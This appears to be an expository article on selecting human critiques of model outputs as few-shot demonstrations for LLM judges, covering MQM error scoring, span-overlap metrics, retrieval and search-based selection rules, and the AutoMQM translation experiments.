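# Choosing human critiques of model outputs as examples in few-shot prompts

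## How a human critique becomes an example in a prompt

A large language model generates text by continuing its prompt, the text it is given. One way to give it a task is to put a few worked examples in the prompt before the unsolved case. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as in-context learning, in which the model handles a new task by conditioning on the examples, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Each worked example is called a demonstration. A prompt with a few demonstrations is a few-shot prompt, and a prompt with only instructions is zero-shot.

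Developers also use few-shot prompts to have a model find faults in a translation, summary or answer that it or another model wrote. Each example in the prompt pairs an earlier output with a person's critique of it. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass by professional linguists over 10,000 translated segments at about $48,920. Calling a prompted model once per segment cost $20 to $385, depending on the model. A few human critiques could therefore help a model review many outputs at low cost, provided that its critiques are close to the human ones.

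A model in this role is called a judge if it grades outputs or marks their errors, and a critic if it writes free-text criticism, though usage varies. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses *LLM-as-a-judge* for any language model that evaluates the outputs of others, while *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *Autoraters*.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats critiquing an answer and judging whether it has a flaw as separate tasks. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a story whose last words give the king's name as "Minecraft Steve", and the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The verdict is only that the answer has a flaw, while the critique identifies what to fix, which is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Saunders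 and colleagues used such critiques to fine-tune models, which changes the weights, but their records have the same parts as a demonstration in a prompt: an input, an output and a critique of that output.

### A demonstration and its prompt

The following case is invented. A notice on a German doctor's door reads "Die Praxis ist am Mittwoch geschlossen": the practice is closed on Wednesday. A model translates it as "The practice is closed at Monday." A human rater marks two errors, the wrong day and the wrong preposition. A developer who wants a judge to review another translation can put that case into a prompt like this:

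```
Mark the errors in the translation. For each error give the
wrong words, the kind of error and its severity (major or minor).

German: Die Praxis ist am Mittwoch geschlossen.
English: The practice is closed at Monday.
Errors:
- "Monday": mistranslation, major
- "at": grammar, minor

German: Der Kurs beginnt erst im März.
English: The course begins first in March.
Errors:
```

The prompt ends after the last "Errors:", and the model continues with a critique of the second translation. The German means that the course does not begin until March, so "first" is wrong. For a critic, the developer would keep the German and the English and replace the list with prose, perhaps with "The notice gives the wrong day. Patients would turn up on Wednesday and find the door locked. It should also be 'on', not 'at'."

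Whether the critique is a list or a paragraph can matter a good deal. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms using a single example in the prompt, on models that are now old. It measured how often the judge put two translation systems in the same order as human raters did. With Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct, itemised errors gave 84.0% and a detailed paragraph 75.5%; with Llama2-70b-Chat, they gave 85.4% and 84.7%. Lu and colleagues recommend itemising on this evidence, but that advice is safe only with the two-step prompt they used, in which one query finds the errors and another counts them. When a single query did both, the list scored lower than the paragraph on the same measure, at 60.2% against 75.2% for Mixtral and 56.9% against 62.0% for Llama.

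### The selection problem

The doctor's notice shows the judge what format to answer in and gives some idea of what counts as major, but it has nothing to do with the German word "erst". A critique in which a rater marked "first" as a wrong translation of "erst" would probably be a better example, if the collection contains one. Someone would have to find that critique and test whether it works better.

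The developer starts with a pool of *N* triples (*x*, *y*, *c*), where *x* is an input, *y* is a model's output for that input and *c* is a human critique of *y*. To get a critique of a new pair (*x*, *y*), the developer picks *k* triples from the pool and orders them into a sequence *D*. The model then produces a critique *ĉ* from *D*, *x* and *y*. *D* is good if *ĉ* agrees with *c\**, the critique a competent person would write of the new pair.

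The obvious method is to try every *D*. With 100 triples in the pool and *k* = 4, there are 100 candidates for the first place, 99 for the second, 98 for the third and 97 for the fourth:

100 × 99 × 98 × 97 = 94,109,400

A pool of 100 triples contains 3,921,225 different sets of four, each with 24 possible orders. Testing each candidate takes a full run of the language model, as Wang and colleagues point out. At one second per run, finding the best demonstrations for one translation would take about three years. A pool of 1,000 triples raises the count to roughly 994 billion. Ignoring order would cut the count by a factor of 24, but order also affects the output. Wang and colleagues note from earlier work that the choice and order of examples can turn a right answer into a confidently wrong one. They add that the same demonstrations can behave differently from one query to the next, so a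 single long search would not settle which demonstrations to use for later inputs.

The second obstacle, which faster computers would not remove, is that identifying the best *D* requires *c\**, and *c\** is missing because the judge is needed only when no person has critiqued the new output. A selection rule therefore has to work from the new input, the new output and the contents of the pool. Researchers can check the rule only on test pairs that have human critiques, and they must keep those critiques out of the prompt. Some designs avoid the choice by using fixed demonstrations. GEMBA-MQM, a translation judge that Finkelstein and colleagues use as a baseline, has the same three in every prompt.

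### What sets critiques apart from labels

Much of the research on choosing demonstrations concerns classification, where the answer comes from a short fixed list. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a demonstration pairs a text with one label, such as the topic of a news item, and the model succeeds if it gives the correct label the highest probability. Human critiques are more complex in several ways, each of which makes selection harder.

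An output can have several correct critiques, so a judge can differ from the recorded one and still be right. For example, one rater may mark "at" and "Monday" as two errors, while another marks "at Monday" as a single wrong time expression. Guidelines narrow the choice but also discard information. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) asked professional translators to divide errors as finely as possible, but to record only the most severe one where several fell on the same stretch of text. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) allows a rater to both like and dislike the same words, such as liking their content but disliking their style.

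A human critique used as an example in a prompt reflects its rater's habits as well as the errors in the output. In the English–German translation data of Freitag and colleagues, one rater often used the category for awkward style and another rarely used it. Raters differ on summaries too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marking errors in the same summaries reached an overlap score of at most 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

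Unmarked text is even harder to interpret. Nobody marked "practice" in the doctor's notice. The rater may have thought it a normal word for a doctor's premises, or may have preferred "surgery" but been focused on the error in the day. The annotations would be the same in both cases. Sometimes the instructions leave errors unmarked. Freitag and colleagues capped the marks at five errors per segment, so any further errors went unrecorded. Raters also often miss flaws. People given model-written critiques by Saunders and colleagues found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

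*JuICE* (2026), a test set of cultural and linguistic errors, tried to catch errors that raters miss. Two native speakers marked each response independently, and a model then proposed errors they might have overlooked. A mark was kept only if every human validator accepted it. This removes doubtful marks, but it also means that the validators may have disagreed about a passage that is left unmarked. When the critique is used as a demonstration, any error left unmarked becomes an example of acceptable text.

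Finally, a critique concerns an output as well as an input. Suppose a second system had translated the same notice as "The practise is closed on Wednesday." The only fault is a misspelt noun, so the critique has nothing in common with the first one. "The gym opens at Tuesday" translates a different German sentence but repeats the error with "at". The usual rules for choosing labelled examples, which favour inputs similar to the new one or a varied set, can miss this because similar inputs can lead to different errors.

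### Scoring the errors

To compare selection rules, researchers need to measure how closely a model judge's critique matches a person's. Translation evaluation has the most developed tools for this because its raters mark errors in a standard form.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, came out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018. The rater highlights the wrong words (the error span), gives the error a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and assigns a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't confuse or mislead the reader. A third level, neutral, is for matters of taste and carries no penalty.

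Major errors carry a weight of 5 and minor errors a weight of 1. The figure of 5 was an empirical choice: Freitag and colleagues tried major weights from 1 to 10, and 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and the power to tell them apart. Minor punctuation errors count only 0.1. A segment too garbled for anyone to separate its errors scores 25, the worst possible result. The doctor's notice has one major and one minor error, so its score is

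(1 × 5) + (1 × 1) = 6

where 0 would be perfect. With several raters, the segment's score is the average of theirs. The number is handy for ranking systems, but it throws away most of what the rater found. One wrong day scores 5, and so do five clumsy phrases. This is why a bare score does not count as a critique.

Agreement on the errors themselves needs a finer measure, usually one based on characters. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) uses this approach, turning each side's marks into a set of character positions and computing a score from the overlap. For example, the doctor's notice could be a test item for a judge whose prompt contains other demonstrations. The human rater marked "Monday" (6 characters) and "at" (2), for a total of 8. If the judge marks "Monday" and "practice" (8 characters), for a total of 14, the two sets share the 6 characters of "Monday".

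- Precision is the share of the judge's characters that the rater also marked: 6/14, or 0.43.
- Recall is the share of the rater's characters that the judge also marked: 6/8, or 0.75.
- Character-level F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.55.

Finkelstein and colleagues give half credit when the judge finds the error but gets the severity wrong. If the judge had called "Monday" a minor error, the 6 shared characters would count as 3, and F1 would fall to 0.27.

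The measure has some flaws. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) gives a score of 1 when neither side marks anything, but every other pair of critiques without overlap gets 0. When a sentence has no errors, a judge that marks one letter therefore scores the same as one that marks the whole sentence. Many judges also quote the erroneous words without giving their position. In a test reported in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), about 86% of one model's error spans occurred only once in the translation. For the rest, the scoring procedure chose the position that best fitted the human marks, which slightly inflates the judge's score.

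F1 can also be computed over whole spans instead of characters, but the two scores are not comparable. Popov and colleagues pair each of the judge's spans with at most one human span, and a single shared character is enough for a match. Suppose a judge marks all 33 characters of the notice as one error. Its character-level precision is 8/33 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.39. At the span level, its one span matches one of the rater's two, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Popov and colleagues accept this leniency because they mainly want to know whether a judge found the error, and they report a stricter variant as a check.

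Both counts treat the judge's mark on "practice" as a false alarm, but the rater may have missed a problem there, so neither count can show whether the judge was right. F1 measures agreement with one rater's marks, which is close to correctness only if that rater is careful and competent. Free-text critiques have no spans to compare, so someone has to read them. Saunders and colleagues had people decide whether each critique was valid and helpful.

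Even a competent reader may be unable to write a trustworthy critique of some outputs, such as a long, intricate program. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising models on tasks whose results people cannot reliably check without help. One such method is to have models write critiques. Saunders and colleagues explicitly state the assumption behind it, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

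## Selection algorithms developed for ordinary labelled examples

Researchers have developed many rules for selecting demonstrations that pair a question with a known answer, such as a label or the solution to a maths problem. A developer with a pool of human critiques can use one of these rules by treating the model's input and output together as the question and the critique as the answer.

The simplest rule, drawing *k* demonstrations from the pool at random, is a surprisingly strong baseline. In classification tests by Wang and colleagues, a random set with one example per label raised average accuracy over five datasets from 66.4% to 73.3% for Llama 3 8B, and from 69.8% to 77.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the query, added only another 1.5 and 2.7 points. Much of the benefit probably comes from showing the model the labels and the format, which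 almost any examples can do.

### Nearest neighbours

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) introduced the rule that later studies usually try to beat. It relies on an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

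sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two are at right angles. The method then takes four steps:

1. Encode the input of every example in the pool and store the embeddings.
2. Encode the new input.
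3. Compute its similarity to each stored embedding and take the *k* examples with the highest values.
4. Put those examples, with their answers, into the prompt ahead of the new input.

*STAYKATE* (2024), which applies the method to scientific text, orders the chosen examples from least to most similar. A developer working with critiques must also decide whether to encode the input, the output or both joined together.

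Choosing the example nearest to the input can give much higher accuracy than choosing one at random. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Edit Once*, tested four models on Banking77, a set of messages from bank customers sorted into 77 intents. With one random example in the prompt, the models got between 3.1% and 5.3% right. With the nearest neighbour instead, they got between 88.6% and 91.2%. This is probably because similar messages often have the same intent, so the example shows the label that the model has to produce. Critiques can't be copied in this way, since a rater's comment that "Monday" is the wrong day can't be reused word for word in a critique of a translation about March.

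### Maximal marginal relevance

The nearest-neighbour rule scores each example on its own, so it can fill a prompt with near-duplicates. *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998) addressed the same problem in text search with maximal marginal relevance, a criterion that raises a passage's score for relevance to the query and lowers it for repeating what the search has already returned. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022) applied this criterion to selecting demonstrations.

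The rule builds the set one example at a time. If *q* is the new case and *S* is the set so far, each remaining example *d* gets the score

λ · sim(*q*, *d*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*d*, *s*)

where the maximum runs over all *s* in *S*. The example with the highest score joins the set. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and at λ = 1 the rule is the same as nearest neighbours. The first pick is always the nearest neighbour, since there is nothing yet for it to repeat.

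Take the translation that was waiting for a critique earlier: "Der Kurs beginnt erst im März", rendered as "The course begins first in March." Suppose that the pool holds three critiqued translations. A and B are about courses that begin in May and in June, and the raters marked spelling mistakes in both. C is about a train that does not leave until the evening, and its rater marked "first" as a wrong translation of "erst". The similarities are invented:

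| Example | Similarity to the new case | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – |
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With room for two demonstrations, nearest neighbours picks A and B. Maximal marginal relevance with λ = 0.5 also starts with A, and then compares the other two:

B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035

C: 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20

It picks C, as it would for any λ below about 0.73. The judge's prompt now includes a critique of the very mistake it has to judge, but only by luck. C was picked because it differs from A, and a sentence about a train with a spelling mistake could have scored just as well.

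On real tasks the penalty for repetition is no sure improvement either. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, compared the rules on four sets of numerical problems and one of commonsense questions (StrategyQA), using GPT-3.5-turbo. Apart from the zero-shot row, each prompt had five demonstrations with worked reasoning, and λ was 0.5. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

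| Rule | GSM8K | AquaRAT | TabMWP | FinQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.0 | 38.2 | 57.1 | 47.5 | 59.8 |
| Random | 67.8 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 81.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.1 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 52.7 | 81.8 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 54.4 | 51.2 | 77.3 | 49.9 | 82.9 |

Maximal marginal relevance beat nearest neighbours on two datasets and lost on three. On GSM8K, both did much worse than using no demonstrations. Purohit and colleagues suggest that examples chosen separately can interfere with one another, or can teach the same skill in different words. An embedding may not detect this redundancy, because a maths problem about apples looks different from one about trains even when both are solved the same way.

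### Searching for good sets

That diagnosis is a reason to choose demonstrations as a group. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) trains a model that assigns a probability to a whole set of demonstrations, rather than scoring each one separately, and reports that this helps most when the set is small.

The gain from choosing examples jointly can be slight, however. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. GPT-4o did everyday jobs in simulated apps such as email and payments, with complete records of earlier tasks as demonstrations. It completed 35.1% of the 168 test tasks with no demonstrations, 58.9% with two random ones, 64.9% with the two most similar, and 65.8% with two chosen jointly to cover the new task between them. The difference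 between the last two results is only one or two tasks.

Purohit and colleagues search for good sets of demonstrations by testing them. Their method, CASE, treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts tries to find the best ones in as few pulls as possible. Each machine is a set of five demonstrations, and a pull means running the model with that set on 20 held-out problems and counting the right answers.

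The developer forms candidate sets by sorting the examples into five clusters and drawing one example from each. CASE keeps a list of the ten sets that look best so far and another of five challengers. In each round, it tests one set from these lists, updates its estimates, and replaces the weakest of the top ten with a challenger if the challenger now looks better. Randomly drawn sets that look better than the challengers can replace them. The search stops when no challenger has a realistic chance of being better than the top ten by more than a small margin.

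CASE needs fewer trials because it estimates the accuracy of sets it hasn't tested. It predicts a set's accuracy by adding up one term per demonstration, where each term is a learned weight times that demonstration's average similarity to the held-out problems. Testing one set therefore improves the predictions for every other set that shares a demonstration with it. However, a sum cannot represent two demonstrations that are useful separately but redundant together, which was also the complaint against the simpler rules, so CASE can detect this redundancy only through the trials.

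Purohit and colleagues report that CASE makes up to 87% fewer model calls than earlier search methods. The 87% figure comes from GSM8K, where CASE needed 480 calls and EXPLORA needed 3,619. On AquaRAT, CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA. The two methods were about equally accurate, with CASE 0.3 to 2.1 points ahead on four datasets and 1.2 points behind on StrategyQA. CASE was much more accurate than nearest-neighbour selection on GSM8K, at 79.9% against 53.1%, but it had no such advantage in classification tests by Wen and colleagues, where the two methods came within 0.3 points of each other on average with either one or four demonstrations in the prompt.

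DiSP, a method from Wang and colleagues, draws random sets of demonstrations one at a time, predicts whether the model will answer correctly with each, and uses the first set that passes rather than searching for the best one. Small models make the predictions and take much less compute to run than the large model. Wang and colleagues call these small models judges, though the models assess demonstrations rather than outputs.

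To train the predictors, the developer runs the large model on each training question with many random sets and records which runs succeed. The success rate, ρ, shows how much the question depends on its demonstrations. If a random set works with probability ρ, then the chance that at least one of *K* random sets works is

1 − (1 − ρ)^*K*

If each draw succeeds with probability ρ = 0.5, three draws give an 88% chance of at least one success. Ten draws give 89% when ρ = 0.2, but only 14% when ρ = 0.015. DiSP therefore uses a first small model to estimate how hard the new question is and set the number of draws. For the hardest class, it skips the search, takes one random set and flags the answer as risky.

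DiSP reached an average accuracy of 77.6% with Llama and 82.9% with Qwen, which is 4.3 and 5.1 percentage points higher than a single random set of examples. Its training and testing took 6.8 minutes per dataset, compared with 157.6 minutes for the slowest of three competing learned methods. The time comparison makes DiSP's speed look more impressive than it is, because it leaves out keyword ranking, which had a higher average accuracy than all three of those methods with both models.

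When Wang and colleagues ran each test question with 1,000 random sets of demonstrations, most questions came out right almost every time or wrong almost every time. A better set could change the answer to the others, which made up 28% of one dataset with Llama but less than 1% of another. If critiques behave the same way, a judge will find some errors and miss others regardless of which demonstrations it sees, and a selection rule can help only with the remaining errors.

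### Editing a retrieved set

Wen and colleagues start from the nearest neighbours and use a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters to edit the set. The small model reads the new question, the retrieved demonstrations and the next-best candidates, then keeps the set, deletes one demonstration or replaces one. Wen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the large model answered correctly with the edited set.

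With one demonstration in the prompt, the trained editor raised average accuracy over three classification datasets and four models from 81.2% to 88.1%. With four demonstrations, the average gain fell to 3.0 points. Training was essential on one dataset, where the trained editor raised accuracy from 52.8% to 65.6% but the same small model without training lowered it to 31.2%. In one timing test, the editor added 11% to the running time.

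To estimate how much a single edit could achieve, Wen and colleagues also tried every possible edit and used the known answers to keep the best one for each question. On a task of sorting questions by type, with four demonstrations, this raised accuracy by 16.8 points for one model and 26.0 for another, compared with 7.4 and 8.2 points for the trained editor. The gains from choosing the best edit probably overstate what a single edit can achieve, because 16 candidates give 53 options per question, including no change, and a model that gets 53 tries will sometimes produce the right label by chance.

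The editor helped little with mathematics. On GSM8K the average change stayed within one point, and on AquaRAT, which the editor had not seen in training, accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.9 points for the two models tested. Writing a critique is more like solving a problem than choosing a label, so the classification gains are a poor guide to how much an editor would help a judge.

### Demonstrations for rating images

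*Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) tested models on a task closer to a judge's, estimating a number from a picture, such as a person's age or the quality of a photograph. The demonstrations were other pictures with their correct numbers. A selector trained by reinforcement learning started with the nearest neighbour and added pictures one at a time. Its reward was the drop in the model's error after each addition.

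The table gives the average error of one model, Gemma 3 4B, with four demonstrations. Lower is better, and the scales differ from row to row.

| Task | Zero-shot | Random | Nearest neighbours | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 6.10 | 10.66 | 7.27 | 6.27 |
| Photo quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Quality after distortion (KADID-10k) | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
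| Beauty of a photo (AVA) | 1.32 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Attractiveness of a face (SCUT-FBP5500) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that learned selection is better for tasks with a factual answer and nearest neighbours for matters of taste. The distinction is not quite that clear, because they count the KonIQ-10k scores as factual even though these are ratings by members of the public. On age, four demonstrations made the model worse however they were chosen, and on the beauty of photos, the learned selector did worse than random choice.

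A human critique of a translation usually mixes the two kinds of task. The wrong weekday in the doctor's notice is a factual error, while a complaint about awkward style is closer to a matter of taste. If the finding held for critiques, no single rule would suit both complaints in the same list. But the study used only scores, and a model can often predict a picture's rating from similar pictures without being able to identify what is wrong with the new one.

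### Retrieving by an unknown flaw

None of these methods can use *c\**, the critique that a competent person would write of the new output. This limits them when a stored critique is useful because its output had the same flaw, since the judge has not yet found the flaw in the new output. Ideally, the developer would rank the pool by sim(*c\**, *c*), the similarity of each stored critique *c* to *c\**. The best available substitute is to rank it by how similar each stored input and output are to the new ones.

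The substitute works well for the bank customers' messages, but there is less reason to trust it for critiques. An encoder that captures the overall meaning of a text will probably place "The course begins first in March" near other sentences about courses and months, since one wrong adverb changes the meaning of the whole so little. Something similar happened with the distorted photographs. For a picture spoilt by motion blur, nearest neighbours returned other damaged versions of the same picture, so the demonstrations shared its subject and not necessarily its fault. (Critiques of other outputs for the same input may still be valuable for other reasons, and one translation judge uses them deliberately.)

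Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their agents. Retrieval compares task descriptions and cannot use the stored solutions, because the new task has no solution yet to compare them with. As a partial workaround, the agent writes down a thought about what to do next at each step, and the system looks up earlier steps with similar thoughts. These short extracts generally helped and added little overhead. However, when the agent already had the two best complete records, adding the extracts left its success rate at 65.8% on the ordinary test and lowered it from 38.7% to 38.2% on a harder one.

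A judge could do much the same by drafting a critique, retrieving similar human critiques and then revising the draft. Systems that look up stored user feedback offer some evidence on this kind of retrieval. However, a mistake in the draft can misdirect the search. If the judge overlooks "first" and complains about the word order instead, it will retrieve critiques about word order and may become more confident in the wrong complaint.

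Maximal marginal relevance suggests a different way out. Its first term compares the pool with the new case, whose flaw is unknown, but its second compares members of the pool with one another, and all of those have critiques. A developer could therefore measure relevance on the inputs and outputs and redundancy on the critiques:

λ · sim((*x*, *y*), (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

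In the example, A and B would then repeat each other because both critiques concern spelling, not only because both sentences concern courses. The prompt would show the judge a range of flaws, one of which might apply to the output being judged. Sampling translation errors by severity and category is similar, but has no relevance term.

The learned methods might do better, since a selector can pick up clues that its designers never gave it. The one trained by Lee and colleagues saw no ages when it chose its pictures, yet it chose people closer in age to the person in question than nearest neighbours did. The text of an output may similarly contain clues to its flaws. But training a selector to use them requires some way to judge whether each critique was good. For marked errors, a program can compute F1 against held-out human marks, although DiSP and the editor would also need a cut-off that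 turns the score into success or failure. For free-text critiques, a person would have to read and grade hundreds of them, or the developer would have to trust another model to do it.

None of these studies reports a test on written critiques. The closest evidence comes from the image ratings, where the ranking of the methods depended on what the model had to judge. A developer who borrows one of these rules would benefit from comparing it with random demonstrations and an empty prompt, since both beat more elaborate choices in some of the tests.

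## AutoMQM: sampling translation errors by severity and category

Translation was an early test case for demonstrations with human critiques. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) showed a model judge lists of errors that expert raters had marked, and measured how the choice and number of lists affected the judge's agreement with raters. They called the method AutoMQM and used two of Google's PaLM-2 models as judges, Bison and the larger Unicorn. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the absolute results are mainly of historical interest.

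The experiment compared two ways of using a judge. In one, the judge scored each translation from 0 to 100, and its demonstrations paired translations with scores. In the other, the judge listed the wrong words, severity and category of each error, and its demonstrations paired translations with error lists written by humans. A program then turned the judge's list into a score using the usual MQM weights. Some runs also gave the judge a reference, a professional's translation of the same text.

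Both methods produce a score, so Fernandes and colleagues could compare each method's scores with the raters' scores using Pearson correlation. This correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The error lists came from WMT'21, the 2021 round of an annual evaluation of machine translation. The test translations came from the 2022 round, in which 13 systems translated 1,315 segments from English into German and 14 systems translated 1,875 segments from Chinese into English. The judge's prompt contained the same demonstrations for every translation in a test run, whereas Specialist, a later translation judge, matches the demonstrations to the input.

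### Sampling with rejection rules

Uniform sampling draws demonstrations from the pool at random, so if most translations in the pool are good, most demonstrations will show good translations. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the pool into score ranges and drawing from each range.

For the error lists, Fernandes and colleagues combined stratified sampling with a program that rejects a set unless it meets these conditions:

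- The set contains at least three errors in total.
- The numbers of major and minor errors differ by no more than two.
- The errors fall into at least two broad categories. Grammar and spelling both belong to fluency, so together they count as one.
- Every source text, reference and translation has between 20 and 400 characters.

The conditions apply to the set as a whole, so a translation with many errors can make up for one with few. In the invented pool below, A, B and C are the translations about two courses and a train from the earlier example, D is the doctor's notice, and E and F are new. All the texts have an acceptable length.

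| | Translation | Major errors | Minor errors | Categories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Course in May | 0 | 1 | fluency | 1 |
| B | Course in June | 0 | 1 | fluency | 1 |
| C | Evening train | 1 | 0 | accuracy | 5 |
| D | Doctor's notice | 1 | 1 | accuracy, fluency | 6 |
| E | Museum sign | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| F | Recipe | 3 | 0 | accuracy | 15 |

With two demonstrations, uniform sampling could draw A and B, which would show the judge two spelling mistakes and nothing serious. Stratified sampling with one range below 5 and another from 5 upwards has to combine A, B or E with C, D or F. That leaves nine pairs, and the rules reject five of them:

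- C fails with every partner, because no such pair has more than two errors.
- D passes with A or B, since each pair has one major and two minor errors in two categories. With E it has only two errors and fails.
- F also passes with A or B, with three major errors and one minor. With E it fails, because three major errors and no minor ones differ by more than two, and all three are errors of accuracy.

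The rules therefore exclude C, the only critique in the pool that deals with "erst", even if the judge's next task is "The course begins first in March." They also exclude E, the only example of an error-free translation. With three demonstrations, either could be included, for instance in the set A, C and D or the set A, D and E. But the rules only make a set varied, and don't select examples for their relevance to the new translation.

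If the same thresholds applied to sets of one demonstration, that single translation had to contain at least three errors from more than one category. None of the six translations in the invented pool would qualify. Going from one demonstration to four would then change the kind of translation the judge saw, as well as the number.

### When the judge copies the score

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), the source of the scoring prompt, used no demonstrations but predicted that adding some would raise accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues tested up to four demonstrations with Bison, drawing 100 different sets for each number. The demonstrations almost never improved the correlation with raters, under either uniform or stratified sampling.

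The scores suggested a likely reason. Without demonstrations, the models nearly always chose from a few values such as 0, 50, 90 and 95, and Bison never gave a 79. After Bison saw a single demonstration with a score of 79, that score dominated its answers across the test. Fernandes and colleagues took this as a hint that the model was overfitting to the scores in the prompt and had not learned much about evaluation from them.

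Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with summaries in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*. They had a version of GPT-3 score news summaries on four qualities, with four scored summaries as examples in the prompt. They drew the examples from a pool of 64 summaries, 16 for each of four articles, and tested the model on 1,536 summaries of other articles. For stratified sampling, they split the scale from 0 to 1 into quarters and took one summary from each quarter where they could, always from different articles.

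Stratified sampling was slightly better than uniform sampling for coherence, fluency and relevance, by 0.02 to 0.03 in rank correlation with human scores. It was much worse for factual consistency, with a correlation of 0.298 compared with 0.486 for uniform sampling. Nearly all the summaries had perfect or near-perfect consistency scores. Uniform sampling reproduced that pattern in the prompt, while stratified sampling added low scores and drew the judge's predictions towards the middle of the scale. Human scores for coherence were spread out, but four randomly drawn demonstrations all had scores between 0.7 and 1.0, and the judge's scores bunched in that range. Jain and colleagues recommend uniform sampling in general because it was more stable and, where it did worse, the difference was small.

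Fernandes and colleagues cite the study by Jain and colleagues as evidence that badly chosen demonstrations can make a judge no better than zero-shot, or even worse. The published results don't show that, because they include no zero-shot condition. The smallest number of demonstrations compared was one, and going from one to four helped only with coherence and relevance. Jain and colleagues also describe their judge as robust to the choice of demonstrations, because three random sets differed by at most about 7 points on any quality. Three sets are too few to show how bad an unlucky draw can be. The AutoMQM experiment itself is better evidence that demonstrations can fail to beat zero-shot prompting.

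### When the judge lists errors

Without demonstrations, the models' error lists were uninformative or hard for a program to read, so Fernandes and colleagues considered this method only with demonstrations. They again drew 100 sets of demonstrations for each set size, now up to six. This time, Bison's average correlation with raters rose with each added demonstration up to four and then levelled off.

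The choice of set also mattered less than it did for scores. Most sets came within 0.05 of the best sets' correlation. Sets that worked well when the judge had a reference usually worked well without one too, and the two results correlated at 0.941 across the sets.

A critique may teach a judge things that a score can't, because it shows which errors lie behind the score. A score is also easy to copy from an example, since any translation could in principle deserve a 79. An error list is harder to copy because "Monday" can't be an error in a translation that doesn't contain the word. The judge has to look for faults in the new text, but it can still reuse the format, the kinds of fault that count and some sense of how serious a major error is.

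This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest only that models overfit to scores and are more robust when they list errors. Part of the contrast could come from the format. A scoring judge can write a number without seeing an example, while the first demonstrations for a list judge may mainly have taught it to write a usable list. One could check this by giving the scoring judge the same translations with both their scores and their error lists. If it stopped copying the scores, the critiques would be a more likely cause.

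Fernandes and colleagues used the rejection rules only for error lists, which further complicates the comparison. Removing the most unbalanced sets may be one reason the remaining sets performed so similarly. The researchers report no test of error lists without the rules, so it is unclear whether balancing severities and categories helped.

### Results with the best sets

The table gives each judge's correlation with the raters' scores. The scoring judges used no demonstrations, and the list judges used the best sets from the experiment above.

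| Judge | English–German, score | English–German, errors | Chinese–English, score | Chinese–English, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison, with reference | 0.394 | 0.369 | 0.322 | 0.355 |
| Bison, without reference | 0.355 | 0.297 | 0.299 | 0.331 |
| Unicorn, with reference | 0.401 | 0.432 | 0.349 | 0.442 |
| Unicorn, without reference | 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.252 | 0.429 |

Listing errors helped Unicorn in every case. It helped Bison in Chinese–English but hurt it in English–German, even with the best sets of demonstrations. So for Bison, the smaller model, demonstrations did little more than bring error listing to about the level of scoring without demonstrations. Neither model came close to MetricX-XXL, which was trained on large numbers of human ratings and reached 0.549 and 0.581 with reference translations.

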